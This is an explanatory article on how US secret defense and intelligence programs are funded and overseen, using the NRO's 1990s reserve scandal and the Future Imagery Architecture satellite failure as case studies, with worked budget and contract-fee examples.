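# Failed secret technology programs and how their costs escaped scrutiny

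## How secret programs are paid for and who is meant to check them

A secret technology program is a government project to develop or buy equipment whose design, purpose or existence officials keep from the public. In the United States, most such programs belong to the armed services or the intelligence agencies, and private contractors do most of the building. These programs produced stealth aircraft and reconnaissance satellites, but also some of the most expensive failures in American procurement. The failures include the A-12, a Navy stealth aircraft that the Pentagon cancelled in 1991 before one had flown, and the Future Imagery Architecture, a troubled family of spy satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which buys and operates US spy satellites, was responsible for the Future Imagery Architecture. The government kept the NRO's existence classified until September 1992.

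Each of these projects had a budget, congressional committees that voted on it, and auditors with some legal claim to see its accounts. Whether the committees and auditors could do their jobs depended on rules about who may know of a program, how its money moves, and what officials must report.

### Levels, compartments and special access programs

Officials classify information by the harm its release would do. The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon's Ecosystem Of Secrecy* describes three levels: information is Confidential if its disclosure would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. A clearance lets a person handle material up to one of these levels, but only if they need it for their job.

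A compartment applies that need-to-know rule by restricting a body of secret information to people on an access list. Even a general with a Top Secret clearance cannot see the information until someone formally gives him access, or "reads him in". Intelligence agencies call their compartmented material sensitive compartmented information. The Pentagon's main version is the special access program, which has stricter access limits and security rules than its classification level normally requires. One program can contain material at several classification levels, so "special access" is not a fourth level above Top Secret, though people often take it for one.

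In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for Congress, examined how the Pentagon planned to protect its most critical assets. The planners had included assets classified simply as Secret or Top Secret but left out compartmented and special access ones. Aftergood (2008) reported in *Some Classified DoD Assets Are Too Secret to Protect* that the Defense Intelligence Agency had held back a list of more than 80 assets because the planning program was not equipped to receive it. A cost analyst or auditor can likewise be fully cleared and still not receive the list they need.

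Special access began as a way around a 1953 decision by President Eisenhower to abolish "restricted", a lower designation that departments had used to keep information from cleared people who didn't need it. Some Pentagon offices responded by inventing access controls without authority. President Nixon gave the practice a formal basis in 1972, but a year later a congressional committee found dozens of unauthorized labels still in use. In 1983 an internal audit exposed the weakness of the early arrangements when it found large financial discrepancies in Yellow Fruit, a covert Army program run from commercial offices near the Pentagon. Someone had submitted a $56,000 receipt for desk calculators. The Army's top leaders had never been briefed on the program, according to The War Zone, and courts-martial followed.

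Programs today fall into categories according to how much the government admits:

- **Acknowledged:** officials admit that the program exists and what it is for, and protect details such as materials or techniques. The B-21 bomber is one. Most of the funding appears openly in the budget.
- **Unacknowledged:** officials may deny that the program exists to anyone not read in. The RQ-170 drone was one until its disclosure. The funding is classified or deliberately hidden.
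- **Waived:** an unacknowledged program on which the Secretary of Defense has replaced normal written reporting to Congress with notice to a few committee leaders.

According to a Pentagon training course, 75 to 80 percent of the Pentagon's special access programs develop or buy technology.

### From the budget request to the contractor

Funding for a sensor on an unacknowledged aircraft starts as a line in an estimate by the program office, the officials who run the project and deal with the contractor. The request is then reviewed by the military service, the Secretary of Defense's staff and the White House budget office, but only by people in those offices who have access. The President then sends it to Congress as part of the annual budget.

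Congress approves a secret program in an authorization act and funds it in an appropriation act. For fiscal 2026, the two defense measures were Public Law 119-60 and Division A of Public Law 119-75, respectively, according to the Congressional Research Service. The intelligence committees write a separate authorization bill for national intelligence. Much of the detail on secret programs is in classified annexes to these bills. Members can read the annexes in secure rooms before they vote, but few outside the relevant committees do.

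Once the appropriation is law, the budget office releases the money in portions, and it passes down through the department to the program office. A contracting officer signs a contract, which commits, or "obligates," the money, and the government pays when the contractor bills for work. Officials normally have two years to commit research money and three years to commit most procurement money, so unspent money is not in itself a sign of trouble. They face limits on moving it to other purposes. *Senate Report 119-51* explains that section 104 of the fiscal 2026 intelligence bill allows transfers of national intelligence money only under the procedure in the National Security Act.

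Budget officials have several ways to hide a secret sensor even though a public law funds it. They can combine it with other projects in a budget line labelled only "Classified Programs". They can give it a code name. Navy research budgets have carried lines such as Retract Larch and Link Plumeria, each with a sum of money and no public description. They can also put its funding in the accounts of an agency that will never control it. For years, the Air Force's published budget has included tens of billions of dollars that the service passes on to others.

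In each case the money still counts toward a published total, but the public cannot match the amount to what it buys. Officials read into the program can, as can committee members and staff with access to the classified budget books, though for a waived program that group shrinks to a handful. The Constitution requires a regular published account of all public money, but in 1974 the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer who invoked that clause to learn what the Central Intelligence Agency spent had no standing to sue. In practice, enforcing the clause is up to Congress.

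### What the public totals cover

The government publishes two intelligence budget totals. The National Intelligence Program funds the intelligence community's work, and the Military Intelligence Program funds intelligence that supports tactical military operations, according to ExecutiveGov. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), a 2007 law requires the director to publish the national appropriation within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, and the government has published its national budget requests since 2011 and its military ones since 2012. No law requires the government to disclose the military total. Successive defense secretaries have chosen to do so, with figures going back to 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

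The requests have grown quickly:

| Fiscal year | National request | Military request | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $73.4 billion | $28.2 billion | $101.6 billion |
| 2026 | $81.9 billion | $33.6 billion | $115.5 billion |
| 2027 | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

The 2027 figures come from ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025.) The military request rose by almost half in one year, and the department gave no breakdown. For scale, the President's 2027 request for everything in the defense appropriations bill was about $1.07 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department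 of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

Congress appropriated $30.9 billion for military intelligence in fiscal 2026, $2.7 billion less than requested. The Department of War released the appropriated figure on October 30, 2026, and Newsroom America published it in *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The National Intelligence Program received $73.3 billion for fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). In fiscal 2024, the two programs together received $106.3 billion.

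None of these sums is the size of the secret budget. Stealth bombers and classified missiles are not intelligence, so their cost falls outside both programs, while some of what the intelligence agencies buy is not especially secret. The Pentagon publishes no equivalent total for its special access programs. Congress once required such a total every year, but only for its own committees.

### Section 119: reports, notice and waivers

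Congress enacted section 119 of title 10 of the US Code in 1987. According to govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the government's official edition, the section requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defense committees by March 1 each year on the total requested for special access programs. For each program, the report must also give a short description, the major milestones, the actual cost in every past year, the estimated total cost, and cost estimates for the current year, the budget year and the four years after that. This is close to what an outsider would need to spot a failing program, since comparing three successive reports could show whether the estimated total was rising while the milestones slipped.

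A second report, due each February 1, covers new programs. It must justify the special access designation, estimate the total cost and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission, so that the committees can spot duplication.

In 2016 Congress passed a law to clear away old reporting requirements. Its list of reports that would end after December 31, 2021 includes "Section 119(a) and (b)", the March and February reports, as the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2019 Edition* (2019) records. Unless a later act restored them, the Secretary no longer has to send either report, although section 119 still contains both requirements, with the end date in a note underneath. The section itself has not changed since 2001. CustomsMobile's *Special access programs*, checked on August 12, 2026, lists no amendment from 2025 or 2026.

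Other parts of the section have no end date. The Pentagon may not start a special access program until it has notified the defense committees and 30 days have passed, a rule that took effect in October 1991. The Secretary must also give the committees notice, normally 14 days, before declassifying a program's information or changing its classification.

Under the waiver in subsection (e), the Secretary may leave information out of a report, case by case, if he determines that including it would harm national security. He must then give that information, and his reasons, to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. Under section 119, these are six bodies, the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber and the two defense appropriations subcommittees, so at most twelve legislators receive the information. By its terms, the waiver covers the reports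 but not the 30-day notice, so the committees should still be notified before a waived program begins. Section 119 does not specify how much a notice must contain.

A neighboring section of the law sets almost identical duties for programs under "alternative compensatory control measures", a lighter form of restricted access. Govinfo's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* shows no end date for their annual reports. On paper, then, the Secretary must now give Congress a fuller yearly account of the less restricted programs than of the more restricted ones. In 2021 Congress added a broader protection to that section, barring the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within those committees' jurisdiction, including special access programs. This is hard to reconcile with the waiver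 power, and neither provision mentions the other.

These rules bind the Pentagon. Comparable ones for special access programs at certain other departments appear in a separate statute on govinfo.

### Who may check a program

The program office sees nearly everything, including the contractor's cost reports, the test results and the schedule, but it also has the most to lose from bad news. Special access central offices in each service and on the Secretary's staff sit above the program office, along with a committee of senior officials that advises on which programs to keep. These bodies control access, so they also influence who else can examine the programs.

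The Pentagon's office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation produces or reviews an independent cost estimate before major programs pass key decisions. An independent estimate is a forecast by people who neither run the program nor bid for it. The 2009 law that set up this role gives the office's director timely access to any department records he considers necessary, including classified and proprietary ones. For large intelligence systems, the Director of National Intelligence must have an independent estimate prepared. These estimates are advisory, and officials can budget below them.

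Inspectors general audit and investigate from within an agency. The Pentagon's inspector general has a general right to the department's records, but the Secretary of Defense may stop an audit that needs intelligence information or other especially sensitive material if he decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must report the intervention to Congress within 30 days. The Director of National Intelligence has a similar power over the intelligence community's inspector general. Congress gets no such report when an audit never starts because no auditor has been given access to the program.

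The GAO works for Congress and can normally demand an agency's records and sue if it does not get them. It cannot sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence governs its dealings with the intelligence agencies. At the Pentagon, it examines special access programs when its staff have access, usually at a committee's request.

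In Congress, responsibility depends on the kind of program:

- The **armed services committees** authorize military programs, including special access ones, and receive the notices under section 119.
- The **appropriations committees**, chiefly through their defense subcommittees, provide the money for military programs and for most national intelligence. They can cut or fence off funds for a program that will not answer questions.
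- The **intelligence committees** authorize national intelligence, including the NRO's satellites, and the law requires the executive branch to keep them "fully and currently informed". The House committee also handles military intelligence; in the Senate that falls mainly to the armed services committee.

Members of Congress don't need a security clearance, but their staff do, and the staff do most of the reading. Briefing a legislator on a waived program meets the legal requirement to notify, even if the legislator has no aide who can check the figures. Without such an aide, the legislator is poorly placed to judge a cost estimate for a radar-absorbing wing. The committees' main leverage is the next appropriation, which only helps if someone on the committee knows what to ask.

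### Three things called waste

When a secret program goes wrong, critics and officials tend to call all the money "wasted". The word covers three situations that have different causes and that different people could catch.

**Lost money** is money spent on something the government never received. The A-12 is a clear example. The loss can be smaller than the total spent, because a cancelled program may leave behind designs, test data or tooling that another project uses. Money can also be lost when Congress knows the risks and approves the program anyway. Preventing these losses requires engineers and cost analysts with access to the contractor's data, who can judge whether the design will work at the price.

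**Unapproved money** is money spent on a purpose that the people with authority over it did not knowingly accept. The purchase may still be useful and even good value. In the 1990s, for example, the NRO built a headquarters that its staff moved into, but several senators said they had not known its full cost. Such spending can be legal, since a vague line in a classified annex can be enough legal cover. The test is whether those who approved the money were shown its full cost and purpose in a form they could recognize.

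**Idle money** is appropriated money left unspent beyond any reasonable need, such as the NRO's reserves in the 1990s. Some unspent money is normal, because satellites take years to build and a prudent manager keeps a reserve for unforeseen problems. It becomes waste when the balance outgrows the need and Congress keeps adding to it. The money isn't lost, but it could have paid for other things, and it lets an agency start projects without asking.

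An ordinary cost overrun does not by itself fit any of the three kinds. If a satellite works but costs twice its estimate, the money is not lost, and it is unapproved only if officials hid the increase from those who kept voting to fund the program. A program can also involve more than one kind, for example when an agency uses an idle balance to pay for a project its overseers have not examined. Most lost money is gone for good, though the government can sometimes recover part of it from the contractor. Congress can cancel an idle balance or subtract it from next year's appropriation, but only if it is told that the balance exists.

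## Tracing unspent money: the NRO's reserves

In September 1995, newspapers reported that the NRO was holding more than $1 billion it had not spent. By May 1996, the figure was close to $4 billion. A CIA inquiry found nothing illegal. The scandal was that the agency needed months to work out how much unspent money it had.

### How a balance builds up

Congress funds most major weapons, such as aircraft carriers, in full at the start, so large unspent balances are normal for them, but it funded spy satellites in yearly instalments. In a May 1996 debate in the Congressional Record, Norman Dicks, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that earlier appropriators had worried that a late budget would disrupt the satellite programs, so the managers kept some money back each year.

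About a month's money would normally cover that, but the balances grew far larger. *The National Reconnaissance Office at 50 Years* (Berkowitz, 2011), the agency's own short history, attributes this largely to the satellites, which took years to build and many of which lasted longer than forecast. When a satellite kept working, its program manager put off buying the replacement. He bought the critical parts, paid the contractor enough to keep its skilled staff together, and held the rest in reserve. Managers also typically added 20 to 30 percent to a contractor's bid, because the NRO built so few satellites of each type that every one was partly a prototype.

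An invented example shows the arithmetic. Three secret programs receive the same sum every year for four years:

- Alder gets $300 million a year to replace a satellite that turns out to last longer than expected. Its manager pays out $250 million in the first year, $100 million in each of the next two, and $200 million in the fourth.
- Birch gets $200 million a year but starts slowly. Its manager pays out $150 million in each of the first two years and $200 million in each of the last two.
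- Cedar's contractor bid $100 million a year, and its manager asked for $130 million in case of trouble. There is no trouble.

| Unspent at year's end ($ millions) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50 | 250 | 450 | 550 |
| Birch | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cedar | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| All three | 130 | 410 | 640 | 770 |

After four years the programs hold $770 million, about eighteen months of spending at their current rate. Congress could give Alder and Cedar nothing in the fifth year, saving $430 million, without stopping any work. None of the managers has done anything odd. Alder will need its satellite eventually, Birch has six months of funding in reserve, and Cedar's manager was being careful. The combined total in the bottom row is alarming, but only someone with access to all three programs can calculate it.

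### From $1 billion to almost $4 billion

The Senate intelligence committee had noticed the NRO's excess balances in 1992. In 1995 its chairman, Arlen Specter, told the Senate that the agency had promised in 1992 to eliminate the excess within four years and had not done so (Congressional Record, *Intelligence Authorization Act of Fiscal Year 1996*, 1995). The balances came up again after the committee began asking about the agency's new headquarters.

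The first public figure, "more than $1 billion", came from congressional sources who disagreed about the total. In the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund*, one aide put it as high as $1.7 billion, while others thought it might be under $1 billion. The higher figure matches an initial agency-wide survey of carried-forward funds that officials had made that summer.

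By January 1996 the reported sum had reached $2 billion. Specter and the committee's vice chairman, Bob Kerrey, said that NRO managers "had no idea" what had happened to the money, according to The Independent's *US spy agency 'mislays' $2bn*. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997) also uses the $2 billion figure, but for the excess that Congress and the administration removed, which was only part of what the NRO had on hand.

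A further review of the agency's records raised the total to $3.7 billion, according to *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie, 2001), another history by the agency's historians. Aviation Week's *Depletion of NRO's budget may have gone too far, Kaminski says* gave $3.8 billion, and members of the House rounded it to $4 billion.

Barney Frank, a Massachusetts Democrat, took the increase as proof that Congress's new limits on the NRO were useless, since the balance had apparently doubled after they passed. Dicks replied that the limits applied to a later budget and that the NRO's new chief financial officer had needed time to go back through all the accounts. Dicks was probably right, because the $3.7 billion figure looks like a more thorough count of much the same money as the $1.7 billion figure.

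Neither total separates obligated money, which officials had already committed, from unobligated money. Laurie describes the funds as obligated but not yet spent. Dicks, who said they were spread over 7 to 12 programs, compared them with the Pentagon's unobligated balances. Congress can withdraw unobligated money without breaking a contract, but taking back obligated money usually means cancelling or shrinking work that a contractor has agreed to do.

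### Why nobody had the total

Until the end of 1992, the NRO worked as three organizations: Program A in the Air Force, Program B in the CIA and Program C in the Navy. Each had its own budgeting system and secrecy procedures. A reorganization then replaced them with directorates for signals, imagery and communications, but the old accounts remained. According to Laurie, program offices did not routinely tell the comptroller at headquarters how much money they had carried forward. Berkowitz adds that few people had the authority to gather all the information.

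The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the CIA visited the NRO in late 1995. Their *Joint Inspection of the National Reconnaissance Office* (1996) found strong controls over satellite development and lax management of almost everything that supported it. The NRO's own inspector general did not consistently check whether managers had acted on audit recommendations, and the former director lacked confidence in him. The joint inspection left the agency's finances to a separate audit that Congress had ordered.

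Secrecy does not fully explain this. John Deutch, who led the CIA and the wider intelligence community as Director of Central Intelligence, testified in February 1996 that the NRO knew the size of its accounts and had reported the balances to Congress every year, but had failed to draw attention to them when it asked for new money (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States*, 1996). Kerrey maintained that Pentagon officials had known of the funds since at least 1989, when the department's inspector general audited the NRO and accepted the size of the reserve.

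Laurie's account that the committees did not receive the information is hard to reconcile with Deutch's. Perhaps the balances appeared program by program in classified budget documents and nobody added them up. Congress almost certainly had not had the full sum, because when officials acknowledged the $4 billion in May 1996, The New York Times described it as nearly twice what they had previously reported. Deutch himself said he had not known how large the balances were, either in his current job or as Deputy Secretary of Defense.

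### A prudent reserve, or money out of reach

The NRO had good reasons to want money in hand. Between August 1985 and April 1986 the United States lost two Titan rockets and the space shuttle Challenger, and the second Titan explosion put a launch pad out of action for more than a year. The agency relied on a small number of large satellites, so losing one or two could remove much of its capacity. With a reserve, managers could respond without waiting for the next budget. Dicks called the balances a "management reserve" and argued that the programs would eventually have needed all the money. Larry Combest, the Republican who chaired the House intelligence committee, attributed the surplus partly to satellites in orbit working so well that their replacements could wait.

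The Senate committee accepted that carrying some money forward was prudent, but objected that nobody else could use it while it sat in the NRO's accounts. Congress was cutting domestic programs at the time, and members could not weigh those cuts against a surplus they did not know about. Bernard Sanders, then Vermont's member of the House, recalled that leaders of both parties had assured him a year earlier that the intelligence agencies needed every nickel. Frank thought the incentives were worse than the bookkeeping. He argued that if an agency could underspend on one program and use the savings elsewhere, it had every reason to keep overstating its needs.

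The launch failures justify a reserve, but not this one. Berkowitz describes an "implicit assumption" that early failures and long satellite lives would balance out, which is much looser than an estimate of what a failure would cost. Separate compartments also make reserves larger than necessary. Launch failures seldom hit every program in the same year, so a shared reserve can be smaller than a dozen separate ones combined, but sharing requires someone who knows what each program holds.

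Deutch also argued that even the size of the surplus should be kept from the public. He said that anyone who followed the NRO's budget over several years could estimate how many satellites it launched, and that the surplus alone would mislead people who did not know the size of the budget. Specter was unconvinced. Deutch's argument applies to publication and does not justify withholding a total from a cleared committee.

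### What happened to the money and the managers

Congress cut $1.2 billion from the NRO's funds for fiscal 1996, and the administration later asked it to rescind another $820 million to pay for operations in Bosnia. Together, the two amounts were a little over half of the final total. Some of the recovered money went to the B-2 bomber and other defense projects. Combest conceded to Frank that none of it had gone toward reducing the deficit. Dicks warned that Congress would have to restore some of the money later, since the satellites still needed replacing. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said the cuts might have gone too far.

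When Specter asked on February 22, 1996, whether there had been any shake-up at the top of the NRO, Deutch said no. The following Monday, he and the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, removed its director, Jeffrey Harris, and its deputy director, Jimmie Hill. Harris had been director since 1994, and Hill had been deputy director since 1982. Lewthwaite reported in *Congress Investigates Secrets Of National Spy Satellite Office* that the two were to move to other jobs in the intelligence community.

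The new director, Keith Hall, ordered a full review of the agency's finances and set up a single accounting system. Laurie considers the NRO a model of financial management by 1999, though this is the agency's assessment of itself. Congress also limited the money the NRO could carry forward to one month's worth. By 2011, according to Berkowitz, the agency was managing its margins to keep the carryover to "a few months", which was more than the original limit but far less than before the reforms. The NRO's next imaging satellites would have too little money in reserve.

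### Checking a balance

An overseer can find idle money with three figures for each program: what Congress appropriated, what officials have obligated, and what they have paid. The figures must be separate for each year's appropriation, because a single total conceals the age of the money. For the invented Alder program at the end of its fourth year, they might look like this, in millions of dollars:

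| Money from | Appropriated | Obligated | Paid | Not committed | Committed but unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 300 | 300 | 50 | 0 | 250 |
| Year 4 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 900 | 650 | 300 | 250 |

The $550 million balance splits into two problems. Alder's manager has not committed any of the fourth year's money, so Congress could have withheld that entire appropriation. He is still within the legal time limit for committing it, so an auditor checking only for violations would find none. The $250 million from the third year is already in contracts, and the overseer should ask whether the contractor is doing the work but hasn't billed for it, or whether the work has stalled.

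The next step is to convert the balance into months of spending and ask what event would use it up. Alder has enough for 33 months. If its manager says the money covers a launch failure, he should be able to show what a failure would cost and how soon he would have to pay. The Senate put a good version of this question to the inspectors general in 1995. The Congressional Record's *Specter (and Others) Amendment No. 2882* (1995) lists among their tasks determining whether any NRO contract had ever met a contingency that required more than 30 days of forward funding. If none had, a reserve of many months would be hard to defend.

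Someone must then add up the balances across every compartment and compare the total with the new budget request. A committee that cannot get every program's figures can still ask for the agency-wide total and subtract the balances of the programs it can see. The remainder is what the other programs are holding, so the committee can tell whether that is $50 million or $2 billion, even without knowing what those programs do.

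### What a financial audit adds

All of this depends on accurate figures. A financial audit checks them by comparing a sample of transactions with contracts, invoices and payment records. Auditors give an unmodified, or clean, opinion if the agency's statements fairly present its finances. The NRO received one for fiscal 2014.

The Defense Department as a whole has never received a clean audit opinion. Its first full audit, for fiscal 2018, ended in a disclaimer, which means the auditors could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. Every annual audit since then, through fiscal 2025, has ended the same way. Congress has given the department until the end of 2028 to pass. Until it does, a committee that asks for a Pentagon program's unspent balance has less assurance that the answer is right than it would with a clean audit.

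Even a clean audit opinion would not have settled the argument over the NRO's reserves. Financial statement auditors check that a balance exists and that the agency has recorded it correctly, but the members of Congress who vote on the budget must judge whether the program needs the money.

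## Judging the bid and writing the contract: the Future Imagery Architecture

Three years after Congress cut its reserves, the NRO ordered a new generation of imaging satellites from Boeing, a newcomer to the business. The Future Imagery Architecture (FIA) was meant to replace a few large satellites with a bigger fleet of lighter ones. Some would carry optical telescopes, and others would use radar, which can see through cloud. The NRO (1999) announced the award on September 3, 1999, called the new system "more capable but less costly" and classified the price. Lockheed Martin had led the work on such satellites for more than 40 years. Boeing beat it by offering twice the performance at half the cost, according to Aviation Week (1999). In September 2005 the government cancelled the optical satellites before any had flown.

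Much of the story is now public because the NRO declassified a file of its letters, briefings and answers to Congress. *Future Imagery Architecture Lessons Learned* includes replies to a Senate intelligence committee audit, which found that the NRO and Boeing had "grossly underestimated" the cost. The auditors also found that Boeing had not reported overruns promptly and that the NRO had not properly informed senior intelligence officials of the trouble. Peter Teets, the NRO's director, called the audit fair and balanced.

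### A bid below the estimate

The NRO bought new imaging satellite designs so rarely that the losing bidder risked having no experts left by the next competition. Jimmie Hill, the deputy director removed in 1996 during the dispute over reserves, later served on an outside team that reviewed FIA. In April 2002 he told congressional staff that the contract had been a "must win" for the companies and that this had led them to bid too aggressively.

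Boeing's team bid less than the money available, as SpaceNews reported. A newcomer can do this more easily than the incumbent, whose own accounts show what such satellites cost. In 2002 a joint task force of two Pentagon advisory boards studied why military and intelligence satellites kept overrunning. It is usually called the Young panel, after its chairman A. Thomas Young, a former president of the aerospace company Martin Marietta. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003), found that incumbents had lost more than 90 percent of recent competitions for space systems. Low bids can be honest, because when several companies make uncertain estimates, the lowest is more likely than the others to have left something out.

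The type of contract also made a low bid fairly safe. FIA's contract was cost-plus, which means the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. If the satellites cost twice the bid, Boeing would recover its costs and forfeit only some of its fee, whereas a company that lost the competition by bidding realistically would get nothing.

The NRO started with a realistic estimate of its own, which fit under the program's cost cap. But budgets were tight, demand for imagery was growing, and Boeing's negotiated price was very low, so officials added work to the program without adding money. They were relying on savings that had not yet been achieved. The agency later concluded that it should have budgeted from the government's estimate instead of the negotiated price.

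The officials who chose Boeing also underestimated the risk in testing the satellites and fitting their parts together. A 2004 review led by Wanda Austin of the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research center, concluded that this was partly because the technical evaluators had not adequately explained the risks to the people checking the price. One of Austin's colleagues, who had interviewed members of the selection team, said they had wanted to believe the new way of buying would work.

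### A cap, more work and a vanishing reserve

Reviewers disagreed about how much harm the cost cap did. Hill's team, led by the former NRO director Martin Faga, told congressional staff in 2002 that the cap was less of a problem than the government's failure to provide enough money in the program's first three years, when engineers most needed it to find and fix design problems. Austin told staff in 2004 that simply having a congressional cap had affected how managers behaved. Don Stone, of the Senate intelligence committee's staff, objected that Congress had always been open to requests for more money, though the cap could still have done harm if managers never asked.

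The work kept growing because the NRO had signed the contract before everyone agreed on the requirements. Each addition forced changes in other parts of the satellite. Some additions came from compartments, and the Senate auditors found that these had caused unnecessary design changes and added cost without benefit. Inspectors general who examined the compartmented work in the summer of 2002 found that the program office had made major changes without clear contract documents, so a cleared auditor would have struggled to work out why the satellite differed from the contract.

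FIA began with about $1 billion in management reserve. By April 2002, according to Faga's team, officials had spent about $900 million of it on work beyond the original program. The reserve was about a sixth of FIA's original estimated cost, which SpaceNews put at $6 billion, so it was not obviously too small. The mistake was letting officials spend it on new requirements, so it was gone when the expected technical problems arrived. Hill said that every major satellite program then flying had benefited from a substantial reserve during development.

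The NRO made FIA's problems worse by putting money for reducing the program's technical risks in the part of its budget request that exceeded its spending guidance, while putting some possibly less important new projects in the core request. FIA's developers also saved money by testing larger assemblies instead of individual parts, which made it harder to tell which part had failed.

### Supervision handed to the contractor

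During the 1990s the Pentagon and the NRO tried to buy equipment more the way private companies do, an approach they called acquisition reform. Under a policy called Total System Performance Responsibility, the contractor took over much of the engineering and management that government staff had done, and officials replaced "oversight" with "insight". A speaker quoted by SpaceNews compared the arrangement to letting "the rabbits mind the carrot patch". For FIA, the NRO relied on commercial parts and practices and cited the expected savings to justify accepting the lower cost.

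One contract clause gave Boeing considerable discretion by letting it propose cheaper ways of meeting technical requirements without a cut in its price or fee. Boeing's own review board could approve changes that did not affect documents under government control. Other changes needed government approval, but that did not guarantee a good outcome. In 2001 government and contractor boards agreed to relax several lower-priority requirements. One change put a satellite in a lower orbit than Boeing had proposed, so each image covered less ground and the satellite needed more fuel. The extra weight made it slower to turn toward new targets, and its ability to cover whole regions fell dramatically. The government was therefore paying more for a less capable satellite. The NRO deleted the clause in June 2003.

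The agency had also lost many of the people who might have caught problems early. The Senate auditors found that the expertise of the agency's staff had declined considerably over 10 to 20 years. FIA's first government team lacked the experience to recognize technical problems or the risk that some new requirements added.

No one was clearly in charge of the whole system, either. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which would task the satellites and process their pictures, was several years behind in its part of the work. It set up a joint office with the NRO to coordinate. The NRO considered the office essential, but the Young panel thought it interfered with the program manager's authority. The panel had a point about authority, but the satellites would be of little use if no one could process their pictures.

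### How the fee discouraged bad news

An incentive contract ties the contractor's profit to its costs. The two sides agree on a target cost, a target fee and a sharing ratio, which divides any saving or overrun between them. Under a 60/40 ratio, the government takes 60 percent of the difference and the contractor takes 40 percent. The basic formula is:

Fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

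A cost-plus incentive contract also sets a minimum and a maximum fee, and the government pays the actual cost plus the fee. A fixed-price incentive contract uses the same formula for profit but has a ceiling price in place of the minimum. The government pays the actual cost plus the profit, or the ceiling price if that is lower. The contractor begins to bear every extra dollar when costs reach this point:

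Target cost + (ceiling price − target price) ÷ government's share

The target price is the target cost plus the target fee.

Consider an invented satellite called Dogwood. The winning company bids $4,000 million, although the government's independent estimate is $6,000 million. The target fee is $320 million, the minimum is $80 million, the maximum is $480 million, and the sharing ratio is 60/40. A fixed-price version of the contract has a ceiling price of $4,680 million. All figures below are in millions of dollars:

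| Actual cost | Cost-plus: fee | Cost-plus: government pays | Fixed-price: profit | Fixed-price: government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 400 | 4,200 | 400 | 4,200 |
| 4,000 | 320 | 4,320 | 320 | 4,320 |
| 4,300 | 200 | 4,500 | 200 | 4,500 |
| 4,600 | 80 | 4,680 | 80 | 4,680 |
| 6,000 | 80 | 6,080 | −1,320 | 4,680 |

Under the cost-plus version, the contractor loses $240 million in fee as costs rise from $4,000 million to $4,600 million. Above that, it has no more fee to lose, and the government pays for any further overrun in full. The government's estimate is well above $4,600 million, so the contractor will probably lose its incentive to control costs before the satellite is finished.

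Suppose the work takes five years and the contractor bills its fee in equal yearly parts. At the end of the first year, when it has billed $64 million, its engineers realize that the satellite will cost $6,000 million. If the company says so, the expected fee falls to $80 million and it can bill only $16 million more over the next four years. If it stays quiet until the end of the fourth year, it will have billed $256 million and must then pay back $176 million. The final fee is the same, but by staying quiet the company has had free use of the extra money for years. In that time the government may also add requirements, and each addition gives the company a chance to negotiate a higher target cost.

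A ceiling price would make the low bid much riskier for the contractor, which would lose $1,320 million if the estimate proved right. It would also give the contractor a stronger reason to hide the overrun while looking for a way out.

FIA's fee plan was more complicated than Dogwood's. It relied heavily on incentive fees set by formula and less on award fees, which officials grant by judgment after reviewing a period's work. In its lessons learned, the NRO called the formula "tortuously complex" but said that almost all the fee depended on the final cost compared with Boeing's bid. The agency concluded that this had pushed Boeing to defend its original estimate long after it had become impossible, and to hold back its small risk reserve while the risks were growing. By April 2002 the overrun had passed 15 percent, leaving no award fee to reward performance or schedule, even though schedule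 was by then the government's highest priority.

None of this proves that Boeing's managers deliberately hid the overrun. But in its account, the NRO agrees with the Senate auditors that problems surfaced late, and in a draft reply to them it said that the fee structure had inhibited contractors from raising those problems. The agency had some interest in blaming the contract, but it was also admitting its own mistake, because it had written the contract.

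### Who knew, and when

Kirk McConnell, of the House intelligence committee's staff, complained in April 2002 that the government and the contractor had consistently said FIA was on track, and that it now appeared to be years and billions of dollars off. The declassified file and the Young report show how the news spread:

| Date | Who learned of the trouble | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2002 | A senior Pentagon official, the staff of the Director of Central Intelligence, then staff of both intelligence committees and the Senate armed services committee | Faga's team reported early underfunding, a depleted reserve and badly designed incentives |
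| October 2002 | The Director of Central Intelligence | Problems continued, and he ordered a new plan |
| May 2003 | Pentagon and Air Force leaders | The Young panel judged the program under contract in late 2002 "not executable" |
| November 2003 | Congressional staff | The NRO described a renegotiated contract and continuing problems with parts |
| November 2004 | Staff of the intelligence and armed services committees | Austin's panel explained the failures in choosing the contractor and estimating the cost |
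| Spring and summer 2005 | The House intelligence committee, then the other defense and intelligence committees | The NRO reported poor performance and sent a review of whether the program was viable |

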